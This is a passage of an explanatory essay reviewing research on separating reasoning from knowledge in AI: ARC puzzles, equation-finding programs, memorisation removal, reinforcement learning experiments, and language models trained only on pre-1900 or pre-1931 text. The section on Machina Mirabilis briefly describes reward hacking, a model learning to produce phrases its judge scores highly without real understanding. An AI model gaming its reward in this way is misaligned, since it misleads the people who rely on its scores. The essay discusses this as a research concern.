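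Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model is a simpler version of the same idea. A single network with 7 million weights improves its answer up to 16 times. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the model's success came from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote, which added about 11 points. Replacing each puzzle's label with a blank or random one reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

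These networks learn a separate solution for each puzzle and get only a little better at puzzles in general, whereas a person who had solved 400 such puzzles would probably find the next one easier. Still, their results show that a machine can often find a rule from a few examples if it has suitable built-in assumptions and enough computing time.

### How large pretrained models compare

Large language models now do much better on both sets of puzzles.

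| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | not published | 98% | 77% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. Progress has been fast. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2, at 81 cents a puzzle. Another company's software, which made the model repeatedly check and improve its answers, raised this to 54%, at $31 a puzzle. Newer models have probably passed 77%.

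The gap between 8% and 77% is weaker evidence for pretraining than it looks, because the large models also have far more weights and computing power, and many had practised on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues gave a version of Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them, so its training data had almost certainly included many ARC puzzles.

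The test puzzles have their own rules, so the model couldn't have just remembered the answers. Chollet and colleagues think it had practised so much on similar puzzles that the test no longer measured how it handles new ones, though they can't say how much the practice helped. They believe that AI reasoning works reliably only where the training data covers the subject and something can check the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. The experiments with the video game and the tumour problem suggest that human reasoning depends on knowledge more than they believe. They responded to the practice problem by replacing the grids with interactive games in ARC-AGI-3.

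### Programs that find equations

Other researchers have used machines to look for physical laws in measurements. One method, *symbolic regression*, searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. BACON, an early program from the late 1970s, used simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. It stopped when it found a value that stayed constant.

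The table shows how this works for the planets. D is a planet's average distance from the sun, as a multiple of the Earth's, and P is the time it takes to orbit the sun, in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
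| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those too. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

Kepler needed many years to find this law, but he also had to work out which two quantities mattered. Nobody would have thought to list the planets' distances from the sun until someone had decided that the planets go round it. BACON's programmers gave the program the results of that work.

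Later programs are much more powerful but get similar help. In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark reported that their program, AI Feynman, had recovered all 100 equations they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The best earlier program they tested found 71. They gave AI Feynman the relevant variables, the units of each, and a list of operations such as square roots and sines. Units alone can reveal most of a law. For instance, the time a pendulum takes to swing depends on its length and the strength of gravity, and the only combination of those two that comes out in seconds is √(length/gravity).

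AI-Newton, a program that You-Le Fang and colleagues at Peking University described in 2025, has to find some of its own variables because it starts without the concepts of mass, force or energy. Fang and colleagues gave it data from 46 simulated mechanics experiments with objects such as balls and springs. The program picks an experiment and some of the concepts it has, and looks for a relationship that holds throughout the experiment, such as a quantity that stays constant. If it finds one, it may define a new concept or test whether the relationship also holds in other experiments. For example, it arrived at a measure of mass from how far a hanging ball stretches a spring.

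AI-Newton found versions of Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. It reused concepts from one experiment in others, a modest case of transfer. It also went beyond its first concepts, as Carey argued a learner can, but it built every new concept out of old ones, as Fodor would have expected.

But Fang and colleagues had given AI-Newton the objects and their positions at each moment, along with the algebra and calculus. They had also chosen experiments that show Newton's laws clearly, and used those laws to simulate the experiments. People took so long to work out mechanics partly because they had to notice that friction was hiding the simpler laws, and the chosen experiments left AI-Newton less of that work to do.

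### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A machine can also predict well without finding the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the movements of planets in about ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict very accurately where the planets would go next.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, though a model that already represented masses and distances the way Newton's theory does should have needed very few examples. When they used symbolic regression to find the formula behind the predictions, they got a complicated, nonsensical one that was different for each sample of solar systems.

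This may be because the model didn't need forces to predict orbits. A planet travels in almost the same ellipse each time, so a model that has worked out the ellipse can continue it. Kepler predicted orbits this way without Newton's law. Both methods work well for an undisturbed planet, but only Newton's can also predict how a falling apple or a spacecraft firing its engine will move. The model had therefore learned much less about what actions would change than its accuracy suggested.

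Pablo Lemos and colleagues got a very different result in 2022. They trained another kind of network on 30 years of movements of the real sun, planets and moons. The network learned the bodies' masses, and symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built in the assumptions that bodies act on each other in pairs with equal and opposite forces, that force equals mass times acceleration, and that the laws are the same in every place and direction.

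A few principles and 30 years of observations were enough, whereas a general-purpose network had failed with millions of solar systems. This is close to what the reasoning-first view predicts. But Newton had discovered two of those principles, and people with a physics education chose to put them in. The experiment shows how much the right principles help a learner, but it didn't test whether a machine could find them.

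### The direction of AI in physics

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. In their rough account, people first predicted patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, then found formulas like Kepler's, and finally found principles that explain them, as Newton and Einstein did. Early AI programs such as BACON looked for formulas. The most prominent recent programs, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather, are extremely accurate but don't produce laws that people can read.

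Shalyt and colleagues think that AI has solved problems within existing theories and found some new formulas, but has not yet made a discovery in physics by introducing a new principle or mathematical framework. They suspect that AI struggles to judge which of many new ideas deserve years of work. Good physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so training data contains little about it. The researchers don't think a lack of creativity explains the absence of such discoveries, because AI systems have surprised experts in Go and mathematics.

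They blame the backward trend mostly on incentives, since developers build what predicts best. They also accept that some subjects, possibly including protein folding, may have no simple law to find. In those subjects, a good predictor would be the best anyone could build.

Large predictors do best where data is plentiful, but new theories in physics have often begun where data was scarce or misunderstood. In such cases a learner has to rely more on its assumptions.

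Shalyt and colleagues propose training a single system on many kinds of physical measurement, in the hope that it will have to learn the principles they share. A system that had to predict both the orbits of planets and the bending of light by gravity might be pushed towards relativity. One reason for doubt is that a model Vafa and colleagues trained on millions of solar systems, all obeying one law, didn't learn that law. But more varied data could make shortcuts harder to use, since one that works for orbits might not work for light.

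The table compares what each system started with, what it learned from, and how far its learning carried over.

| System | What its makers built in | Data | Transfer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Complete rules, board-shaped network | 21 to 44 million games against itself for each game | None, with a new network for each game |
| MuZero | Legal moves in the current position, exact score | Its own play, including 20 billion frames for each Atari game | None between games |
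| CompressARC | Symmetries and picture operations | One puzzle at a time | None, with a new network for each puzzle |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Repeated revision, altered copies of puzzles | Examples from 960 puzzles | Slight, as 560 extra puzzles raised its score from 31% to 41% |
| AI Feynman | Relevant variables, units and operations | A table of numbers for each equation | None between equations |
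| AI-Newton | Objects, positions, times, algebra and calculus | 46 simulated experiments | Concepts reused within mechanics |
| Model of Vafa and colleagues | A general-purpose network | About ten million simulated solar systems | Poor, from orbits to forces |
| Network of Lemos and colleagues | Two of Newton's laws of motion, symmetries of space | 30 years of solar system data | Not tested outside the solar system |

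## Separating reasoning from knowledge in language models

Programs like AlphaZero started with very little knowledge. Language models allow the opposite experiment because they start with a great deal. Researchers can remove some of that knowledge, or control what a model reads during training, and then test whether it can still reason.

The result of removing knowledge from a language model depends on the kind of knowledge removed. Pretraining text mixes facts, such as rust containing oxygen, with procedures that work across subjects, such as changing one thing at a time to find a cause, often in the same paragraph. If a reasoner can do without the facts but not the procedures, defenders of the reasoning-first view can argue that those procedures are what they mean by general reasoning. They would still have to explain where the reasoner gets the procedures.

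### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that pretraining does two unrelated things. A model picks up facts from the internet, and it develops small internal algorithms, such as one for continuing a pattern it has just seen. Karpathy wants to keep the algorithms and remove many of the facts, leaving what he calls the *cognitive core*. It would know how to solve problems and what an experiment is, and it would look facts up. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum post published a few weeks before he first used the term, proposed much the same thing under the name "pure-reasoner model".

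Karpathy's main reason is that models rely too much on their memories. He had written his own routine for synchronizing several processors, and his coding assistants kept trying to put the standard one back, according to an excerpt in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. He also thinks people benefit from having bad memories, because this forces them to look for patterns. Nobody can recite a long string of random characters after reading it once, but a model can sometimes repeat one after seeing it once or twice in training.

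A model's weights also store facts poorly. Patel estimated that Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, stores about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or part of a word) of its training text. For text in its prompt, the model uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a vague memory of a book read a year ago. A model gives much better answers when the relevant chapter is in its prompt.

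Karpathy guessed that a core might need only a billion weights, compared with about a trillion in the largest models. He blames their size on the training data, most of which he considers rubbish that the models have to memorise. Developers can't simply delete the facts from the data because, as Karpathy wrote in a 2024 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge. He therefore expected that developers would need larger models to rewrite the data before they could build smaller ones.

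So even in Karpathy's plan, the core would learn from a model trained on nearly everything written. He is also sceptical of starting with trial and error. In OpenAI's early Universe project, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys almost at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn. He thinks today's agents can do such tasks because they start out as language models. He told Patel that the core would need some basic knowledge, since it couldn't think in its head if it had to look everything up.

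In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi accepts that a model with fewer facts would be cheaper to run, but doubts that knowledge hinders the model. He thinks a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would be "kind of dumb". This is a fair objection to a reasoning core that can't look things up, but a weaker one if the core can, provided it knows what to look for.

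A small core might lose procedures along with the facts. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* describes experiments by Huang and colleagues, who added two simple number tasks to ordinary training text at various frequencies. Only the larger models reliably learned the tasks when they were rare. A small model would learn briefly from a rare example, then lose most of that learning while training on common text. Showing the rare tasks more often helps, so a well-chosen training set might solve this, but someone would have to know which procedures to include.

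Karpathy still held the idea in March 2026. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he said it should be possible to have "much smaller models that still have the cognitive core", each specialised for a particular job, but that he hadn't seen much of this yet. Two months later he joined Anthropic. According to La Nación's *Del Rubik al cerebro ampliado con la IA*, he is building a team there that uses Claude models to speed up research on pretraining.

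### Removing memorised text from a model

In 2025, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried something close to what Karpathy had suggested. They looked for the parts of a trained model that stored memorised text and removed them.

The method uses the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. Changing the weights slightly usually raises the loss, and *curvature* measures how steeply it rises when the weights change in a particular direction. Curvature is high for a single memorised passage because even a small change to the relevant weights stops the model from reproducing it.

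The opposite is true when the loss is averaged over many passages. Suppose one change to the weights raises the loss on a single memorised passage by 10 and doesn't affect the other 999. The average loss rises by 0.01. Another change damages a process the model uses everywhere, such as tracking what a pronoun refers to, and raises the loss on every passage by 0.5. The average then also rises by 0.5, which is 50 times as much. Directions with low average curvature therefore tend to hold material the model seldom uses, including memorised text.

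Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied this to OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights whose training data is public. Measuring the curvature in every direction would take far too much computation, so they used an approximation. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each table of weights they studied, they recorded the signals going in and the corrections that training would send back. From these records they calculated a set of output directions with strengths λ and a set of input directions with strengths μ. Then

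curvature of output direction i with input direction j ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

They rewrote each table as a sum of such pairs, kept the pairs with the highest curvature, up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* tested for memorisation by giving the model 64 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continued with the next 48 exactly. It reports that accuracy on tasks of pure memorisation fell to between 3% and 16% of its original level, while logical reasoning stayed about the same or improved slightly. The model could still answer factual questions when given the relevant text, as a cognitive core would have to, but it became worse at recalling facts without the text.

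The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic. In one school maths problem, it set out the right steps but got the final calculation wrong. The model seems to have stored part of the procedure for adding 30 and 60 in the same way as memorised text, much as people remember their multiplication tables. Facts and procedures are therefore harder to separate inside a model than in theory.

An experiment with images suggests that memorised material can hide what a model has learned. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its pictures, which it could reproduce only by memorising them. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of these pictures and the true one for 10.5%. Afterwards it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%, although its training had not included their true labels. This supports Karpathy's suspicion that memory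 can get in the way, at least when the memories are wrong.

The language results show that a model can do some kinds of logical reasoning without much of its stored knowledge. But Merullo and colleagues edited the model after pretraining, so they couldn't tell whether its reasoning would have developed if it had never learned those facts. Their method also keeps the parts of the model that are used often, which only partly overlap with the parts used for reasoning. It might fail to distinguish a valuable but rarely used way of reasoning from a memorised passage, and remove both.

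In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (AAAI 2026), Mutian Yang, Jiandong Gao and Ji Wu tried to separate knowledge from reasoning without changing any weights. They had 15 models answer three sets of questions twice, once immediately and once after thinking step by step. They attributed the immediate answers to knowledge and any change after thinking to reasoning.

Thinking helped with mathematics, physics and chemistry but could make answers worse in subjects that depend mainly on facts. Larger models were better at both knowledge and reasoning, but improved more in knowledge. This fits Karpathy's idea that much of a large model's size goes into memory. The measure separates knowledge from reasoning only roughly, because a quick answer can involve some reasoning, and a model that thinks for longer may also recall more facts.

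### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar languages

Another way to separate reasoning from knowledge is to give a model a task it can already do, but in an unfamiliar setting. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) did this with two obscure programming languages in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, another version of *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*.

BF has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat a section of the program. To print the letter K, which computers store as the number 75, a program might add ten to a cell seven times, add five, and print the result. In the other language, Befunge, the commands lie on a grid, and the program can run through them in any direction.

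The tasks, which included printing two letters, sorting five items and calculating a factorial, would be easy in Python. Han and colleagues gave the models the full rules of each language and worked examples with explanations, so the models didn't need to know either language beforehand. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with ten examples for the printing tasks.

| Model | BF: print | BF: sort | BF: copy | Befunge: print | Befunge: Fibonacci | Befunge: factorial |
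|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

A sorting program in BF is long and awkward, and a person who had just read the rules might fail to write one too. But GPT-4o also never managed the task of copying five characters, which takes only ten commands, one to read and one to print each character. The models had all the facts they needed and had seen the same task many times in other languages, so they lacked a way of applying a familiar procedure to unfamiliar material.

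OpenAI's o1 did much better in BF. It had gone through extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which Han and colleagues think probably explains the difference. But it had no advantage in Befunge, and it failed the Fibonacci and factorial tasks completely. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better programmers, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

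### Learning to reason from rewards alone

Han and colleagues blame next-word prediction. A model that reads "5 + 3 = 8; 2 + 1 = 3" can reduce its errors by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. It would be more likely to learn multiplication from "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12", but people seldom write out their working like this. Han and colleagues therefore want models to produce their own working from the start of training and be rewarded when it leads to the right answer.

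They point to AlphaZero, which surpassed a predecessor that had begun with human games. Since AlphaZero differed from that program in other ways as well, they ran a more careful comparison on a small Go board. One program learned only by playing. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then improved through reinforcement learning, which tried to maximise

reward − β × (difference from the imitating program)

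Developers often use a penalty like this with language models, which may otherwise start producing gibberish that happens to earn rewards. The program that had learned only by playing won 66% of its games against the other when β was 0.1, and 92% when β was 0.5.

The penalty seems to have caused much of the harm. Han and colleagues accept that, without it and with unlimited training, the two programs might play equally well. So the experiment shows that staying close to what people do is a disadvantage, but not that having learned from people is one in itself. Go also has a small set of moves and a clear winner, unlike most questions people ask a language model.

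Han and colleagues' experiment with a language model is further from what they propose. They asked Qwen 1.5B, a small pretrained model, which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given one. Two vectors are perpendicular if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives zero, as with (−2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The model initially got 89% of the test questions right, and reinforcement learning raised this to 93%. When they trained it on questions and answers without reasoning steps before using reinforcement learning, it got every training question right but only 80% of the test questions.

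That is good evidence against training on answers that leave out the working. But both versions had already had ordinary pretraining, so the experiment can't show what a model would learn without pretraining. Han and colleagues said that training a language model from scratch with rewards was still too difficult.

The difficulty is the size of the search. A language model chooses each token from about 40,000 possibilities, so the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer at random is 1 in 40,000^10, or about 1 in 10^46. Even if many answers are acceptable, nearly all random text is nonsense and earns no reward, as with Karpathy's agent at its keyboard. If the model chose from only ten symbols, the chance would be 1 in 10^10, and a computer can search that many answers.

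Han and colleagues therefore suggest training a model first on artificial tasks that use few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules, then slowly adding more symbols and harder tasks. Once the model could reason, developers would keep its middle layers and retrain the first and last layers to handle ordinary language.

They would store facts in an external memory. The model would see only a small amount of text at a time and would learn through rewards what to fetch from the memory and what to write to it. They hope that a model with less text in view would find fewer misleading patterns and have to look for general ones. This resembles Karpathy's cognitive core, except that the model would learn to reason from artificial tasks instead of the internet.

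One objection is that storing the results of reasoning saves work, as Lenat and Feigenbaum argued. Han and colleagues accept this, but want the machine to be able to separate reasoning from knowledge when a problem is new. They also admit that artificial tasks may fail to teach some kinds of reasoning that people use in ordinary language.

### What rewards can add to pretraining

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. It's hard to tell with commercial models, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training data themselves.

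The researchers trained small models, with 100 million weights each, on arithmetic stories. In a very simple story, a zoo might have two elephants and four more lions than elephants, and the model would have to work out how many animals there are. This takes two operations, 2 + 4 = 6 and 2 + 6 = 8. The program that wrote the stories could vary the number of operations and the setting separately, so the same calculation could be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

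In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on 10 billion tokens of stories with 2 to 10 operations, and then on other stories through reinforcement learning. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 128 attempts did. The second figure is a better test of whether a model can solve a problem at all.

On stories with up to 10 operations, practice made single attempts more reliable but didn't increase the number of stories the models could solve in 128 attempts. On stories with more than 10 operations, that number rose by up to 42% when the models had practised on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which were slightly too hard for them at first. Practice on much harder stories didn't produce such gains.

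A short calculation helps explain why. In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the method strengthens whatever the better attempts had in common. If all of them fail, it learns nothing. With six attempts, which is the number Zhang and colleagues used in their cost estimates, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^6

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 10%, this comes to 47%. If p is one in 10,000, it is only 0.06%, and nearly all the practice is wasted.

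The second experiment is more relevant to transfer. The models read stories with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest, with 2, in a second setting. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of stories in the second setting. All the models then practised on 200,000 problems, half of them in that setting.

When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models' skill did not transfer to it with practice. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve even stories with 20 operations in that setting. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning can combine basic operations in new ways, but only if pretraining already included those operations.

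The models with no such stories could add and subtract after much practice in the first setting, but they failed to transfer this skill to the second, even with 100,000 practice problems. Part of the reason may be that they had not learned what the words in the new setting meant, just as a person who is good at arithmetic can't solve a word problem in a language they don't know.

One per cent is still about 100 million tokens, or roughly as many words as 750 long novels. Huang and colleagues found that small models forget rare tasks, which suggests that a larger model might need a smaller share, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one model size.

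Zhang and colleagues also tried an intermediate stage called *mid-training*, which trained the models on worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before practice began. This combination beat practice alone by 10.8% on the hardest stories, with the same total computation. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers improved results on single attempts by a further 4% to 5%. Both changes gave the models more guidance about how to reason.

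These experiments support the knowledge-first side on procedures but not on facts. The models couldn't learn from rewards alone in a setting they hadn't read about. They did learn to solve 20-step problems without reading any facts about the real world, since everything in the stories was invented. But the ability they gained was narrow, and they couldn't answer questions about real things such as rust.

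### Where models learn procedures

With ordinary models, researchers can look for the documents that taught the models to reason. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Laura Ruis and colleagues, 2024) examined two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and five million documents from their pretraining data. For each of 80 questions, it estimated how much each document had influenced the models' answers.

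Half of the questions were factual, and the model's answer to each of these depended mostly on a different set of documents. The most influential documents often contained the answer. If a model can name the world's tallest mountain, for instance, the name probably appeared many times in its training data.

The other questions were simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The same documents tended to influence the model's answers to every question of the same kind, whatever the numbers were. The most influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, with a formula or computer code, and hardly ever contained the answer.

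These models had therefore learned procedures from many examples and applied them to new numbers, rather than just remembering the answers to reasoning questions. This supports the reasoning-first side, because test answers in the training data don't explain everything that models do. But people wrote the examples, so the models learned people's methods as well as their facts.

Ruis and colleagues looked at only a small sample of the pretraining data, and they could only estimate each document's influence. Their reasoning questions were also easy and purely mathematical. Explaining why a nail rusts faster in salt water requires both a procedure and some chemistry, and it would be much harder to tell which documents supplied each.

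### Pretraining without language

If models need procedures more than facts, they might be able to learn some procedures from data that contains no facts. Several groups have tested this by training a model on artificial patterns before training it on ordinary text.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Michael Hu and colleagues trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on English. Every opening bracket had to be closed later in the string, and pairs of different kinds could overlap. To predict such a string, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open, which also helps with long sentences. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed 33% fewer training tokens to predict English text as well as one trained only on English.

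Cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that follow a simple rule, also work as training data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained language models on automata with different rules and then tested them on puzzles and chess moves. The models did best after training on rules with complex behaviour. They did worse after training on very regular rules, and often after training on chaotic ones too.

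Han and Pulkit Agrawal, who had worked on the proposal to learn reasoning from rewards, tried a related idea with Dan Lee and Akarsh Kumar in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). They used small, randomly chosen neural networks as the rules of cellular automata and trained a model on 164 million tokens of the automata's output. The model then learned ordinary language up to 1.6 times as fast, and its final predictions were up to 6% better. A model first trained on ten times as much web text instead gained less. Training on automata also improved results on some tests of mathematics and programming.

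This result is surprising if pretraining matters only because it supplies information about the world. A likely explanation is that each automaton follows a different hidden rule, so the model can't memorise one rule and must learn to infer each new one from the preceding data. In web text, by contrast, a model can often do well by remembering phrases.

The experiment supports part of Han and colleagues' plan, since it shows that a model can learn something useful from meaningless symbols and carry it over to language. But the model learned by prediction, not from rewards, and it still trained on a great deal of human text afterwards. The automata only made that later training more efficient. Training on automata would not teach the model that iron takes up oxygen from the air, though it might help the model find the pattern sooner in a row of jars.

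## Language models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have a lot of background knowledge, but the answer wouldn't be in its training data. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), Hassabis made the proposal at a conference in New Delhi and expects an AI to pass this test within a decade.

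A cutoff of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the sun should bend starlight. A model trained on those papers would already have the idea that Zahavy considers the crucial jump. It would still have to find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years. To test whether a model could make the jump itself, its developers would have to leave out everything from late 1907 onwards.

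In May 2026 five researchers, including the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, described a more detailed procedure called the *Einstein Test*. Experts would choose a past breakthrough and collect what people knew just before it, and the AI would train on that collection. The experts would then point out the problems that scientists of the time couldn't solve. The AI could ask for the result of any experiment that was possible at the time, and the experts would have someone carry it out if necessary. To pass, the AI would have to find a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

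The wording of the problem could easily give the answer away. Harel, Stone and their colleagues warn against this, but one of their own examples shows how hard it is to avoid. For special relativity, they suggest asking the AI to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a prediction of Einstein's 1905 theory that physicists first confirmed in the late 1930s, so the question would give the AI one of the theory's conclusions.

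Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers could test a model on a discovery that should be too recent to appear in its training data, and see whether it starts producing the right questions. This avoids having to train a model on old texts. But each discovery is useful only until new models are trained on texts about it, and discoveries as important as relativity are rare.

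### Hiding the answer from a modern model

Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much cheaper than training one only on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such an instruction doesn't reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For instance, a model told that it is 1911 might advise a traveller not to book the Titanic's first voyage, without mentioning an iceberg.

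In *AInstein* (2025), Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead disguised landmark discoveries as puzzles, leaving out the usual technical terms, and asked models to solve them. A puzzle about rust might describe a hard grey solid that turns brown and gets heavier in damp air, and ask why.

Most modern models would probably recognise rust at once. A better disguise would make this harder, but the discovery would still be somewhere in the model's weights. Gemini 3 recognised ARC puzzles from grids of numbers alone, so a model may need very few clues. If it solves a disguised puzzle, nobody can be sure that it reasoned its way to the answer. Failure is more informative, because a model that can explain rust but not the grey solid was probably relying on the word "rust".

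### Machina Mirabilis

In a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla (2026) kept later discoveries out of the training text by training a new model, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens written before 1900. Reading that much text would take a person more than 370 years at eight hours a day. The model has 3.3 billion weights. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and used reinforcement learning, with a modern language model scoring its answers.

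In his prompts, he described observations that had puzzled physicists and pointed out which accepted assumptions might be wrong. Some of the answers came close to modern physics. In one, the model wrote that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and in another, that gravity and acceleration may be equivalent within a small region.

Einstein proposed in 1905 that light arrives in packets whose energy depends on its colour, partly to explain how light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light of the same colour knocks out more electrons, but they don't leave any faster. Bluer light makes them leave faster. This is easy to explain if light comes in packets, but hard if it is a continuous wave. Philipp Lenard published the key measurements in 1902, so a model trained on nothing written after 1900 can get them only from its prompt. Supplying them is fair, since Einstein had them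 too.

Pointing out the suspect assumption gives away much more of the answer. If a prompt describes Lenard's results and adds that light might not be continuous, the model only has to give the obvious alternative, that light comes in separate pieces. Einstein had no such hint, and the wave theory had worked extremely well for decades.

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. He thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has put into words before. Hla's prompts named the assumption, so much of the task became choosing an explanation rather than inventing one.

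Hla himself doubted that the model understood its answers. He also worried about *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to get high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. A small model could learn that its judge gives high scores to sentences about definite quantities of energy, and produce them whenever a prompt mentions light.

The judge can also pass on modern knowledge. A judge that only chooses the better of two answers gives the model at most one bit of information per choice, so 10,000 choices could supply up to 10,000 bits, 20 times Yudkowsky's estimate for the laws of physics. Most of these bits would concern grammar and style, but a judge with knowledge of quantum theory could still gradually steer a model towards it, even if the training data contained no text from after 1900.

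In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) independently tested several models on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. GPT-1900 got 24% right on the harder set, about the score expected from guessing. They tested the basic version, which had not yet learned to answer questions, so Hla's final model might have done better. But a model that can't answer school science questions is unlikely to have worked out quantum physics by reasoning.

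Hla, who publishes his models under the name mhla, also trained one on text from before 1905. mhla's *GPT-1905* describes the model as the same size as GPT-1900 and trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its training text covers Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity. It can process only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words, which leaves little room for a long derivation.

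### talkie

The best-known model of this kind is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. A 1930 cutoff is too late for a test on relativity or quantum mechanics. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

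They also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on text from the web. Any difference between the two must therefore come mostly from their training text. The twin did better on average in standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, so much of the twin's apparent advantage came from questions about the modern world. The two models were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic.

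Levine and colleagues then tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and the model had 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than those trained on the web, which is full of computer code. Larger old-text models did slightly better than smaller ones, but all their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example.

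The most impressive solution was a decoder for a simple cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. The model was given the encoding function and wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

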